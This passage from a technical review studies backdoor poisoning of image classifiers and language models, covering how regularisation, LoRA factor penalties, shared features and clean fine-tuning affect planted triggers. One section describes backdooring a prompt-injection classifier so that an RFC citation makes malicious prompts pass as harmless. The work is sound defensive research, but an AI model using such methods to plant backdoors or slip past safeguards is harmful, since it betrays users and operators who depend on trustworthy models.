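Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger trigger always makes the attack more successful. This is consistent with Flynn and colleagues' formula, because Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and testing. In the formula, the response to a trigger of the training size is α·h_v, which keeps rising as the trigger gets larger.

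The third result is that a trigger of a given length does the most damage when it points in the direction in which the clean data vary least. This agrees with the findings of Wang and colleagues and of Seddik and Seddik.

Flynn and colleagues checked the results on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, with about 9,600 training images, 5% poison and a small patch in the corner as the trigger. A logistic regression behaved much as the theory predicts. A ResNet-18, which the theory doesn't cover, also showed all three patterns. But they kept the penalty fixed and varied only the trigger, so only the formulas support the theory's predictions about λ.

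### Raising the penalty

Take unlimited data (τ = 1), a noise variance of 1 in every direction, a μ of length 1 and 5% poison. Let the trigger have a strength of 4.53 in both training and testing, which is where h_v peaks when there is no penalty. At λ = 1, both a and b are 2, so

D = 3 × 2 + 0.05 × 2.95 × 4.53² ≈ 9.03

h_v = 0.05 × 4.53 × 3.9 / 9.03 ≈ 0.098

The clean accuracy is Φ(h_μ/σ) and the attack success rate is Φ((4.53·h_v − h_μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the output.

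| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alignment h_v | 0.164 | 0.098 |
| Benign alignment h_μ | 0.469 | 0.307 |
| ASR | 71% | 66% |
| Clean accuracy | 82.7% | 83.0% |

These figures are calculated from Flynn and colleagues' formulas, not measured in an experiment. The penalty cuts h_v by 40% and h_μ by 34%, so it affects the two tasks almost equally. Increasing the penalty further doesn't help much. The predicted labels depend on the ratio of the two alignments, and the ASR falls only to 55% as λ grows without limit. A classifier trained without poison would have an ASR of 16% from ordinary errors.

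The result changes if the clean data vary little along the trigger. Suppose the noise along v has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, and the trigger is ten times smaller to match. Without a penalty, the ASR is again 71%. At λ = 1, h_v falls by 98% and h_μ by 36%, which lowers the ASR to 17% with no loss of clean accuracy. h_v shrinks more because the penalty adds 1 to both variances, which are 0.01 along the trigger and 1 along the clean signal.

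Weight decay can therefore suppress faint triggers in the directions where an attacker would otherwise need the least strength. The attacker can respond with a stronger trigger. At the original strength of 4.53 in this low-variance direction, the ASR is still 87% at λ = 1. A real clean task may depend on fine details that vary little across the data, and weight decay would suppress those too.

### When the directions overlap

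The worked example has no overlap to reduce, because μ and v are perpendicular and their noise is independent. Flynn and colleagues' more general formulas measure the interaction between the tasks by μᵀ(λI + τC)⁻¹v, where C describes how the data vary and I is the identity matrix. If μ and v are perpendicular but noise along them has a correlation of 0.5, raising λ from 0 to 1 halves the corresponding cosine, from 0.5 to 0.25 in size (with τ = 1 and equal variances of 1). Raising λ therefore does separate the tasks, but only by reducing the overlap caused by correlated noise. If μ and v themselves point in similar directions, that overlap remains even when λ is large.

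Strong weight decay can discourage a model from learning an overlapping backdoor, because opposite labels for similar inputs require large weights. In the toy adapter, the smallest weights that give a response of +1 to v_c and −1 to v_t have a squared length of 2/(1 − c), which is 2 when c = 0 and 10 when c = 0.8, compared with 1 for the clean task alone. Weight decay doesn't make the backdoor easier to remove once the model has learned it.

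### Weight decay on A and B

In LoRA, the weight update is the product of two trained factors, A and B, and weight decay normally applies to the factors instead of the product. Among all pairs of factors with the same product, the smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is the sum of the product's singular values. Penalising the factors is therefore different from penalising the update.

In the exactly solvable case from the discussion of rank, the clean task has strength 3 and the backdoor has strength 1, in perpendicular directions. With a loss of ½‖M − BA‖², a penalty on the product BA divides both strengths by 1 + λ, while a penalty on the factors B and A subtracts λ from each strength, down to a minimum of zero.

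| Penalty | Clean strength | Backdoor strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| On the product, λ = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| On the factors, λ = 1 | 2 | 0 |

So weight decay on an adapter's factors can remove a backdoor that the same penalty on the full matrix would only shrink. But it removes weak directions whether or not they are malicious. In the earlier example, the clean directions had strengths 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the backdoor had strength 0.4. Removing the backdoor takes λ = 0.4, which also removes the weakest clean direction and reduces the others to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

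The calculation is only a rough guide to practice, because the popular AdamW optimiser applies weight decay separately from the gradient and typical decay settings are much weaker than those in the example.

### Penalties that can tell the tasks apart

Weight decay has no information about which weights serve which task. Other constraints do. One option is to train two adapters side by side, one for each behaviour, and penalise any overlap between the input directions they use:

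penalty = γ·‖A_c·A_tᵀ‖²

where γ sets its strength. The penalty is zero when every row of A_c is perpendicular to every row of A_t.

In the toy adapter, such a constraint would not change the combined weights w if training fits both behaviours exactly, because the two required responses already determine w within the plane of v_c and v_t. It would change how w is divided, with one part, w_c, along v_c and the other, w_t, perpendicular to v_c. Deleting w_t would leave the clean response at exactly 1, even when c = 0.8. The benefit comes from keeping a record of the split, which ordinary joint training does not do.

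Gradient routing, which Wybitul and colleagues used to isolate their models' biology knowledge, goes further and decides which parameters each training example may change.

Both methods need to know which examples belong to which behaviour. That requirement is reasonable for biology articles, but a developer who could identify the poisoned examples would delete them. A penalty against an unknown backdoor has to rely on some sign of it that doesn't require labels.

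*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) uses unusually large weights as such a sign. It tests a penalty on these outlier weights when each class of training images has its own faint added pattern, which works much like a trigger. If the threshold is badly chosen, the penalty either constrains normal weights, which harms the model, or misses the outliers. The penalty also works less well as the patterns get stronger, because the network can learn them without outlier weights.

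Regularisers can also penalise features. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that one based on the soft nearest neighbour loss, a measure of how mixed the classes are, cut the average ASR from 82% to 51%, although its results varied widely. All but one of the regularisers tested changed the ASR more than clean accuracy. An attacker who controls training can do the reverse, and Wang and colleagues describe an earlier attack with a term that pulls clean and triggered features together.

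The effect of weight decay also depends on which layers it is applied to. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), which studies models trained jointly by several parties, reports that weight decay on every layer could lower test accuracy. Applying it only to the last convolutional layer made the backdoor much harder to insert, but there was still a trade-off with the model's performance.

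### Ordinary regularisers during poisoned training

**Weight decay.** *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) adds a weight penalty to the combined loss and gradually increases the backdoor's share of that loss. With 1,500 training images in two classes, strongly penalised classifiers learned the backdoor more slowly. Some settings gave high clean accuracy and a low ASR, but fewer did when the trigger was larger or more visible. According to one sentence in the paper, the best linear classifiers were among the weakly regularised ones, but this contradicts the rest of the results and is probably a mistake. The weights of linear classifiers also grew as the classifiers learned the backdoor, as the toy calculation would suggest.

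Weight decay seems to matter much less in neural networks at the values people normally use. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 models with different settings and estimated how much each setting affected the results. Weight decay, at values up to 0.001, explained an estimated 1% of the variation in clean accuracy and 1% of the variation in resistance to backdoors. Luong and Chen poisoned their language models with a stronger decay of 0.01 and still obtained an ASR above 95%, although they had chosen their training settings to reach that level.

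Changing many ordinary settings together has a larger effect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov searched for combinations of learning rate, batch size, optimiser, label noise and other settings that make a backdoor harder to learn. They measured the share of training data an attacker must poison for the backdoor to reach about half its full strength. Across five datasets, this share rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

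On CIFAR-10, the number of poisoned images needed rose from 3 to 16, for an artificial trigger designed to be easy to learn. Raising the requirement about ninefold lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. The resistant settings also lowered accuracy on cats when the researchers removed 90% of the cat images. This fits the calculation for A and B, in which the penalty removed whatever was weak, including part of the clean task.

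**Early stopping.** Cinà and colleagues compared 10 and 50 epochs of fine-tuning for pretrained image classifiers, which is a rough test of stopping early:

| Model and poisoning rate | ASR, 10 epochs | ASR, 50 epochs | Clean accuracy, 10 epochs | Clean accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 5% | 41.6% | 52.6% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50, 5% | 72.0% | 80.7% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18, 15% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 95.7% | 97.2% |

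Stopping early lowered the attack success rate by about 10 points at the lower poisoning rate and by only 1 point at the higher one. Using the smaller network had a bigger effect than stopping early.

Early stopping can help only if the network learns the backdoor later than the clean task. Zhang and colleagues' networks, which started from random weights, learned the backdoor first, so stopping early would have kept it and left the clean task partly unlearned. Early stopping suits pretrained models better, since they have probably learned some of the clean task before fine-tuning begins.

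**Dropout** switches off random inputs or units during training. For a linear model with squared error, dropping inputs is equivalent on average to a weight penalty that scales with each input's mean square. Unlike weight decay, it doesn't penalise a trigger more for being faint, so it should be worse at suppressing one. The experimental evidence is thin. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov included dropout in a search over network designs for small images of clothing, which raised the amount of poison needed by a factor of 6.9 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The search also varied the activation function and layer settings, so dropout may have contributed little.

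Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report the clearest test on a jointly trained adapter in *Amulet*. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 67,349 film-review sentences, with "cf" as the trigger. For some adapters they used differentially private training, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to protect the privacy of individual training examples. A smaller privacy budget ε means stronger protection and more noise.

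| Poisoned examples | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, ε = 8 | ASR, ε = 1 | Clean accuracy, ε = 8 | Clean accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | about 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

An adapter trained normally on clean data had an accuracy of 95.8%. Compared with that, the milder setting lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points with 67 poisoned examples and by 2 points with 3,367. It prevented almost all of the backdoor in the first case but almost none of it in the second.

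How well limiting gradients suppresses a behaviour depends on how many examples teach it. Each poisoned example can push the weights only so far, and noise drowns out a push that few examples share. But thousands of poisoned examples pushing in the same direction overcome the limit, just as the clean examples do. Adding much more noise doesn't solve this. Going from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowered clean accuracy by several points and hardly changed the attack success rate.

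### Preferences without a penalty

Waheed and colleagues' ordinary adapters also help to test implicit regularisation. Weight decay is explicit, because it adds a term to the loss and so changes which weights are best. Training can also favour some solutions implicitly, because of where the weights start and how they change. LoRA training starts with B at zero, so the first updates are small, and it tends to build up strong directions before weak ones.

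A single direction shows why. Let a and b be its entries in A and B, and let s be the strength that would fit the data exactly, so the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent changes them at the rates

change in a = b·(s − ab)

change in b = a·(s − ab)

Each factor's growth depends on the size of the other. If a starts small, growth is slow at first and then accelerates, and it accelerates sooner for a larger s. If training stops at the right moment, the model has learned the strong clean directions but not a weak backdoor. If a starts large, the strong direction's lead over the weak one is much smaller.

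This preference fades as training continues. The changes stop only when ab equals s, so even a weak direction reaches its full strength with enough steps. With an explicit penalty of λ on the factors, the final strength is s − λ, or zero if s is smaller than λ, however long training lasts.

The experiments suggest that the implicit preference is a weak defence. With ordinary training, Waheed and colleagues' rank-8 adapters learned an almost complete backdoor from 67 poisoned examples. Lelle's rank-8 adapters learned a weaker one, perhaps because training was too short for a weak direction to finish growing.

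The learning rate can also determine how far that growth goes. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes rank-16 adapters trained on equal amounts of poisoned and ordinary data at a range of learning rates. At low rates the backdoor did not form reliably, and at high rates the model's usefulness collapsed, sometimes along with the backdoor. No single rate produced both a reliable, specific backdoor and a useful model in all the settings tested, so a rate that prevents a backdoor in one adapter may allow one in another.

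## When the trigger and the task use the same features

A backdoor and a normal task can depend on the same features even when fine-tuning stores them in different weights. Suppose a backdoor changes an early layer of a film-review classifier so that the trigger "cf" activates a feature that normally represents praise, while clean training improves how a later layer uses that feature. The two changes affect different weights, so the cosine between them is zero. But both behaviours depend on the praise feature, so deleting it would damage both.

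Researchers first looked for this kind of overlap in image classifiers, mostly by checking whether triggered images formed a separate group in feature space. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studying language models looked at individual features and components instead.

### Clusters in image classifiers

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a trigger that blends a second image faintly into the picture. They plotted the features from just before the output layer using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The triggered images formed their own cluster at a poisoning rate of 10%, but at 1% they mixed with clean images of the attacker's target class.

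The size of the poisoned group may explain this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, so poisoning 10% of them creates a group as large as a class, while poisoning 1% creates one a tenth that size.

Min and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, on clean images. At poisoning rates of 10% or more, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 5%. At 1%, the ASR of the blended trigger was 98% before retraining and 99% afterwards. They conclude that clean and backdoor features are entangled at low poisoning rates, and designed a defence, feature shift tuning, to separate them. Retraining on clean images never teaches the output layer to treat triggered images differently, but this was also true at 10%, where retraining worked, so the change in the features is a plausible explanation.

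Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, measured the mixing with a number instead of a plot. They drew 800 images from each class, along with 800 poisoned images that they treated as an extra class. For each of 1,000 other clean images from the attacker's class, they found the k nearest neighbours in the full feature space. The entanglement ratio of a group g is

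ER(g) = average share of the k neighbours that belong to g

If the ratio is high for the poisoned group, the poisoned images lie among the clean images of the attacker's class.

They compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. In supervised models, the poisoned group's ratio was about the same as any unrelated class's. In a model trained on CIFAR-100 with MoCo, a contrastive method, it was about 31%, roughly equal to the ratio for the attacker's own class. The neighbours of a clean image from that class were therefore about as likely to be poisoned images as clean ones from the same class.

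In supervised training, the label alone can link the trigger to the attacker's class, so the network can ignore the rest of a poisoned image. Contrastive training uses no labels. The only link is that the trigger appears in pictures of the attacker's class, so the network has to represent the trigger and the picture's content together. When Li, Pang and colleagues strengthened the trigger, the attack success rate under supervised training rose to about 100% and stayed there. Under contrastive training it rose and then fell, presumably because a very strong trigger drowned out the content that tied it to the class.

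The backdoors also differed in how easily they could be removed. In a supervised model, deleting about 240 of the neurons that were least active on clean images reduced the ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy. In contrastive models, the ASR and clean accuracy fell together, and removing the backdoor meant deleting almost every neuron. This is good evidence that mixed features can make a backdoor harder to remove, at least by pruning. Pruning can fail even when subtracting a direction would succeed, as in the two-weight toy adapter.

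The poisoning rate can't fully explain mixing. These supervised models were trained at a poisoning rate of 1%, but their triggered images formed a separate cluster on CIFAR-10, while those in Min and colleagues' models did not. Both groups used a ResNet-18, but they used different triggers and chose the images to poison in different ways.

### When clean features compete with the trigger

The choice of images to poison matters because a model can learn to predict the attacker's label from ordinary features instead of the trigger. In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who can reach only part of the training data. With the same number of poisoned images, the attack success rate was highest when the images came from all classes, lower when they came from one class other than the attacker's target, and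 lowest when they came from the target class and kept their correct labels (a clean-label attack).

Suppose the attacker's target class is "fish". If a poisoned picture shows a frog but is labeled "fish", its features point to "frog", so the network needs the trigger to fit the label. If the poisoned picture shows a fish, it already contains the right features, which the network also learns from all the clean fish pictures. Once those features produce the right answer, the loss on the poisoned picture is small, so training does little to strengthen the network's response to the trigger.

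Li, Sun and colleagues call this entanglement, but their evidence is indirect: attack success rates and heat maps of the image regions that influenced the output, not measurements of shared features. They also found that the restrictions weakened a blended-image trigger more than a small patch, which they attribute to the blended trigger looking more like ordinary images.

### Mixed does not mean inseparable

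The two groups may be separable even if they look mixed in a t-SNE plot, because t-SNE distorts distances and a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the directions in which the features vary.

Clean and triggered images can look mixed in a plot and still be easy to separate. A ResNet-18 has 512 features before its output layer. Suppose that both groups of images vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the trigger shifts the average by 4 in one direction. Two images from the same group are typically √(2 × 512) = 32.0 apart, and two from different groups are √(2 × 512 + 4²) ≈ 32.2 apart. The groups would look heavily mixed in a plot based on distances, but a flat boundary halfway between the two averages would classify 97.7% of the images correctly. The entanglement ratio avoids the distortions of t-SNE by using all 512 dimensions, but it also depends on distances,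 so a high ratio doesn't rule out such a boundary either.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports a direct test on models that reason in hidden states instead of words. A linear probe (a classifier with a flat boundary) separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly at every poisoning rate down to 1%. It still separated them perfectly after regularisation shrank the distance between them by a factor of 16.

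Probes have also worked on backdoored adapters. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained rank-16 adapters on 1,000 examples at a poisoning rate of 10%. Their probes separated triggered from clean inputs with 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer onwards. These probes could draw curved boundaries, so the result doesn't show that a single direction is enough to separate the inputs. A probe may also detect only that the trigger's words are present, which a model without a backdoor could represent too.

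How well triggered inputs can be separated also depends on what they are compared with. A working backdoor must produce different outputs for the same frog picture with and without the trigger, so the last layer has to separate the two versions. It doesn't have to separate the triggered frog from a real fish, which is the harder comparison that the image studies made. Probes also need examples with the trigger, which a defender may not have.

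In later papers, whether triggered inputs look separate from clean ones depends on the model and the measure as well as on the backdoor. *SABRE-FL* (2025) shows clean and triggered images clearly separated in CLIP's features, and *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) shows triggered inputs as separate clusters in the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found no visible cluster in a speech model, but it plotted the directions with the most variation, which can miss a trigger that causes little variation. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that clean-label poisoned images overlap with clean ones when measured by one model's uncertainty, but tend to stand out when measured by another's.

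Even a perfect boundary between triggered and clean inputs is little help in predicting how much removing the backdoor will harm the normal task. That harm depends on what else the model uses the trigger's direction for. In the toy adapter at c = 0.8, v_c and v_t are easy to tell apart, yet projecting out v_t removes 64% of the intended clean response.

### Triggers that generalise

One sign that a backdoor uses existing features is that it responds to inputs that never appeared in the poisoned data. Lelle's trigger for the prompt-injection classifier was a citation of one section of one RFC, a numbered document of the kind that defines internet standards. Lelle put 42 phrases, one of them the training trigger itself, in front of malicious prompts and measured how often the adapter labelled the prompts harmless:

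| Text before the prompt | 20 poisoned examples | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training trigger | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFCs without a section number | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other standards (such as ISO, CWE and NIST), with a section number | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 0% | 3% | 5% |

The adapter learned to respond to RFCs, not to citations of technical standards in general. With few poisoned examples, other RFCs triggered the backdoor only about half as well as the original one, so the adapter generalised to other RFCs as the backdoor became stronger. With 50 poisoned examples, writing "rfc" in lower case made no difference. These results suggest that the adapter connected the attacker's label to a representation of RFCs that the base model already had, although Lelle inferred this from behaviour and did not examine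 the features.

The feature the backdoor uses depends on the model and the trigger. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned the first word of the same trigger, "per", and responded to 90% of prompts that began with it in lower case and 5% of prompts with other openings. When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common words, the first model learned a case-sensitive combination of them, which did not carry over to the other categories.

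A backdoor that generalises beyond its exact trigger is less well hidden than the model's clean accuracy suggests. The classifier would also let through a malicious prompt that cites some other RFC, but a test set with few such prompts wouldn't show this. Removing the backdoor could still do little harm to the clean task, because a prompt-injection classifier rarely needs the model's representation of RFCs and would probably work almost as well with it suppressed. A backdoor can therefore rely on features of the base model that hardly matter for the clean task.

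### Features shared between backdoors

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands, many of which match recognisable concepts. Mahmoud and colleagues used one to compare a backdoored Qwen3-8B with the original model on the same triggered prompts. For each of three backdoors, they listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

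Such an overlap would be very unlikely if the features were random picks from a list of about 65,000. But the comparison was with the original model, not one fine-tuned on clean data, so features that change in any fine-tuning could also recur. Interventions are better evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the five features, one at a time, in models with four backdoors that they had not used to select them. The two most effective features reduced the ASR as follows:

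| Backdoor | Reduction from feature F33881 | Reduction from feature F25828 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label, from an adapter | 96% | 0% |
| Harmful advice when a certain country is mentioned | 79% | 81% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 44% | 100% |
| Wrong sentiment label, from a direct weight edit | 42% | 5% |

The features transfer between backdoors, but no single feature works against all of them, and none removed the backdoor made by editing weights directly. Amplifying a feature could also produce the attacker's behaviour without a trigger. For the sentiment adapter, amplifying one feature did this on 89% of clean prompts. The backdoors used different triggers, so the features probably represent something that happens after the model has recognised a trigger.

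This kind of sharing helps a defender, who can plant known backdoors in a copy of a model, find the features they use, and suppress the same features in a suspicious model. Mahmoud and colleagues also blocked the five features during poisoned training, which cut the ASR of a backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%. They had less success with detection. A detector trained on one backdoor and tested on others scored between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

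Backdoors that cause refusals were harder to block during training, which the researchers attribute to overlap with the model's normal safety behaviour. Suppressing a feature used by both the backdoor and the safety behaviour could make the model less likely to refuse requests it should refuse.

### Features shared with the clean task

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, try to count features of this second kind. They recorded how active each sparse-autoencoder feature was in a clean and a poisoned model, with and without the trigger. Two features from their news classifier show the main contrast:

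| Type of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |

An interaction feature is almost inactive unless the poisoned model receives the trigger, so deleting it should have little effect on the normal task. A mixed feature is also active on ordinary inputs, and the backdoor makes it stronger.

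Zeng and colleagues classified the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. When the poisoned examples had false labels, 27 to 35 were interaction features and 9 to 13 were mixed. In clean-label attacks, where the labels were correct, only 10 to 16 were interaction features and 23 to 26 were mixed. This agrees with the competition in image classifiers, where training on correctly labelled poisoned images put less pressure on the network to rely on the trigger alone. The counts of mixed features may be too high because the category includes every feature that fits none of the other definitions.

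The difference affects which defences work. On a Llama model, two existing methods reduced the average attack success rate of false-label backdoors to about 16% and 17% but left clean-label ones at around 90%. A third method reduced the clean-label average to 31% but left the false-label average at 92%.

A backdoor that shares features with the clean task can sometimes be removed without much harm to that task. Zeng and colleagues reset suspicious features to reference levels while the model was running. This lowered the ASR to at most 10.8% in most false-label settings and at most 15.4% in most clean-label ones, and largely preserved performance on the clean task. The mixed feature in the table shows why this can work. Deleting it would remove its ordinary activity of about 28 as well as the extra 24 that comes with the trigger, whereas resetting it to 28 removes only the extra. The equivalent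 in the toy adapter is to subtract exactly the backdoor's component instead of projecting out its whole direction.

### Which components carry the backdoor

The attention part of each layer is divided into many units called heads. Yu and colleagues looked for the heads that carry a backdoor. They ran the model on clean inputs, replaced one head's output with its average output on triggered inputs, and measured how much more likely the attacker's answer became. They then deleted the 32 highest-scoring heads, roughly 3% of the total, and tested the model on triggered inputs:

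| Backdoor | Llama-2-7B, ASR before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong news category | 100% → 10% | 92% → 31% |
| Fixed refusal | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 76% → 4% | 79% → 54% |

The paper's summary describes a drop of more than 90% from deleting about 3% of heads, but only two of the six cases had a drop that large. In the other four, much of the backdoor must depend on other heads or on the feed-forward parts. Lelle's patching experiments and the deletion experiments by Liu and colleagues both pointed to the feed-forward parts of adapters. These findings are compatible if attention heads carry information about the trigger to the position where the model writes its answer, and feed-forward parts help turn that information into the attacker's output.

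Yu and colleagues also added up the 32 heads' average outputs on triggered inputs to make a "backdoor vector". They subtracted it from the model's internal state at one layer, trying each layer in turn. At the best layer, this cut the ASR for harmful requests from 76% to 0.4% in the Llama model, but only from 79% to 56% in the Qwen model. Adding the vector to clean inputs raised the ASR from zero to between 27% and 100%. The backdoor therefore behaves somewhat like a switch, but the vector also includes whatever those heads normally output, so subtracting it could disturb the clean task. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a cleaner estimate for image classifiers. It uses the difference between an image's features with and without the trigger, so the ordinary content mostly cancels.

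### Separate detection, shared output

The clearest comparison between a backdoor and a normal ability comes from Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One short Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for choosing the output language in ordinary text. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists shared three to six heads. Chance would give an index below 0.01. They conclude that the triggers work through the model's existing language components,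 and they warn that deleting those heads could harm its general abilities.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads combine the words of the trigger. Through much of the middle of the network, probes trained to recognise French classify the model's state as English. The trigger's signal is still present there, and disrupting it stops the switch to French. In the last layer, the feed-forward part turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

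Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels in directions perpendicular to the one that usually represents French. Their measurements weaken this claim, because the French direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal seems hidden. The probes' failure is better evidence that the signal differs from ordinary French.

The two studies are consistent if the model recognises the trigger separately but produces French in the usual way. This resembles the rank-1 example, where two behaviours had different input directions but the same output direction. The best defence would then be to break the connection between the trigger and the French output. Deleting the output features would damage the model's ordinary French. Overwriting the whole internal state at the position that carries the trigger's signal, as Kulumba and colleagues did, can make the text incoherent.

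Finding that connection is harder than finding features that respond to the trigger. In the same 8-billion-parameter model, *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified sparse-autoencoder features that separated triggered from control inputs almost perfectly, but how well a feature separated them was a poor guide to whether it caused the switch. Suppressing a selected set of features did stop triggered French output. These backdoors were learned during pretraining, when every weight could change. An adapter has far fewer parameters for building new output features, so its backdoor may depend even more on features the base model already has.

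## Removing the backdoor by further training on clean data

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is clean fine-tuning, training the model further on trigger-free data. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether there is a backdoor. But clean examples do very little to change the weights that produce the backdoor.

The toy adapter shows why. Training on clean inputs changes its weights w only along v_c. Raising the clean response by δ adds δ·v_c to w, which changes the trigger response by only c·δ. The backdoor doesn't change if the model already fits the clean data (δ = 0) or if the two directions are perpendicular (c = 0, as in the orthogonality argument). At c = 0.3, raising the clean response from 0.4 to its target of 1 moves the trigger response from −1.7 to −1.52, and the backdoor still works.

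Weight decay shrinks weights that the model never uses on clean data, but very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, such a weight loses less than 1% of its size in 40,000 steps.

### When the clean loss is already low

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in a real network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with a blended-image trigger. They fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training images. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 98% to 82%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.5%. The network already fitted those images, so the gradients in its last convolutional layer were tiny and the neurons' weights barely changed. Neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger had no larger gradients than the others.

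Clean fine-tuning worked against some backdoors. Across ten attacks, it lowered the average attack success rate from 96% to 39%. The rate fell below 2% for small patches and for a trigger that warps the image slightly, but stayed above 90% for two other attacks.

A shortage of clean data is not the only obstacle. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on all the clean samples they had. They then measured both losses along the straight line from the original weights θ₀ to the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

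θ(t) = θ₀ + t·(θ₁ − θ₀)

At t = 1, where fine-tuning had stopped, the loss on triggered inputs was still low for three of the four attacks. When the researchers moved the weights further in the same direction, up to t = 2, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped substantially with little effect on the clean loss. Clean training had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early, because going further would not have lowered the clean loss.

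Wei and colleagues explain this by assuming that θ₀ is a minimum of the backdoor loss. Near a minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so moving twice as far increases it about four times as much. This holds only if the backdoor loss curves upwards in the direction of movement. In a direction that triggered inputs don't depend on, the curvature is zero and moving further doesn't increase the loss.

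### Making the weights move

Several methods keep the clean data but alter the training so that the weights have to change. FT-SAM, by Zhu and colleagues, uses sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step it finds the small change to the weights that would most increase the loss on clean data, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The change allowed for each weight is proportional to the weight's size, so large weights change more. In these networks, the neurons most involved in the backdoor tended to have large weights. For the blended trigger, FT-SAM cut the ASR to 4.9% and left clean accuracy at 92.4%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

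Feature shift tuning, by Min and colleagues, works on the output layer instead. They suspected that clean fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates because it changes the features too little. To test this, they replaced the output layer with a random one, froze it, and retrained the layers below it. Across eight backdoors with poisoning rates of 1% or less, the average attack success rate was 15% afterward, compared with 74% after ordinary fine-tuning, but clean accuracy fell by about 3 points.

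Their final method also starts from a random output layer, but trains it together with the rest of the network. It minimises

L_clean + α·(w · w_old), with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

where w is the new output layer's weights and w_old the original ones. Because the length of w is fixed, the second term depends only on the angle between the two, and it is lowest when they point in opposite directions. The features then have to change for the network to keep classifying clean images correctly.

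Using 2% of the training data and ten epochs, this method cut the average ASR over 19 CIFAR-10 backdoors from 88% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, the ASR fell to 0.2%, but clean accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 79.7%. The penalty pushes the output layer away from everything it had learned, including what it needs for the normal task, and training on a small clean dataset has to restore that part. This is probably harder for more demanding tasks.

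Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, build on the fact that reordering hidden units doesn't change a network's outputs. Their method has two stages:

1. Copy the backdoored model and reorder the copy's units so that they match the original's as badly as possible. Train a curved path through weight space between the two models, using only clean data, and take a model from near the middle of the path.
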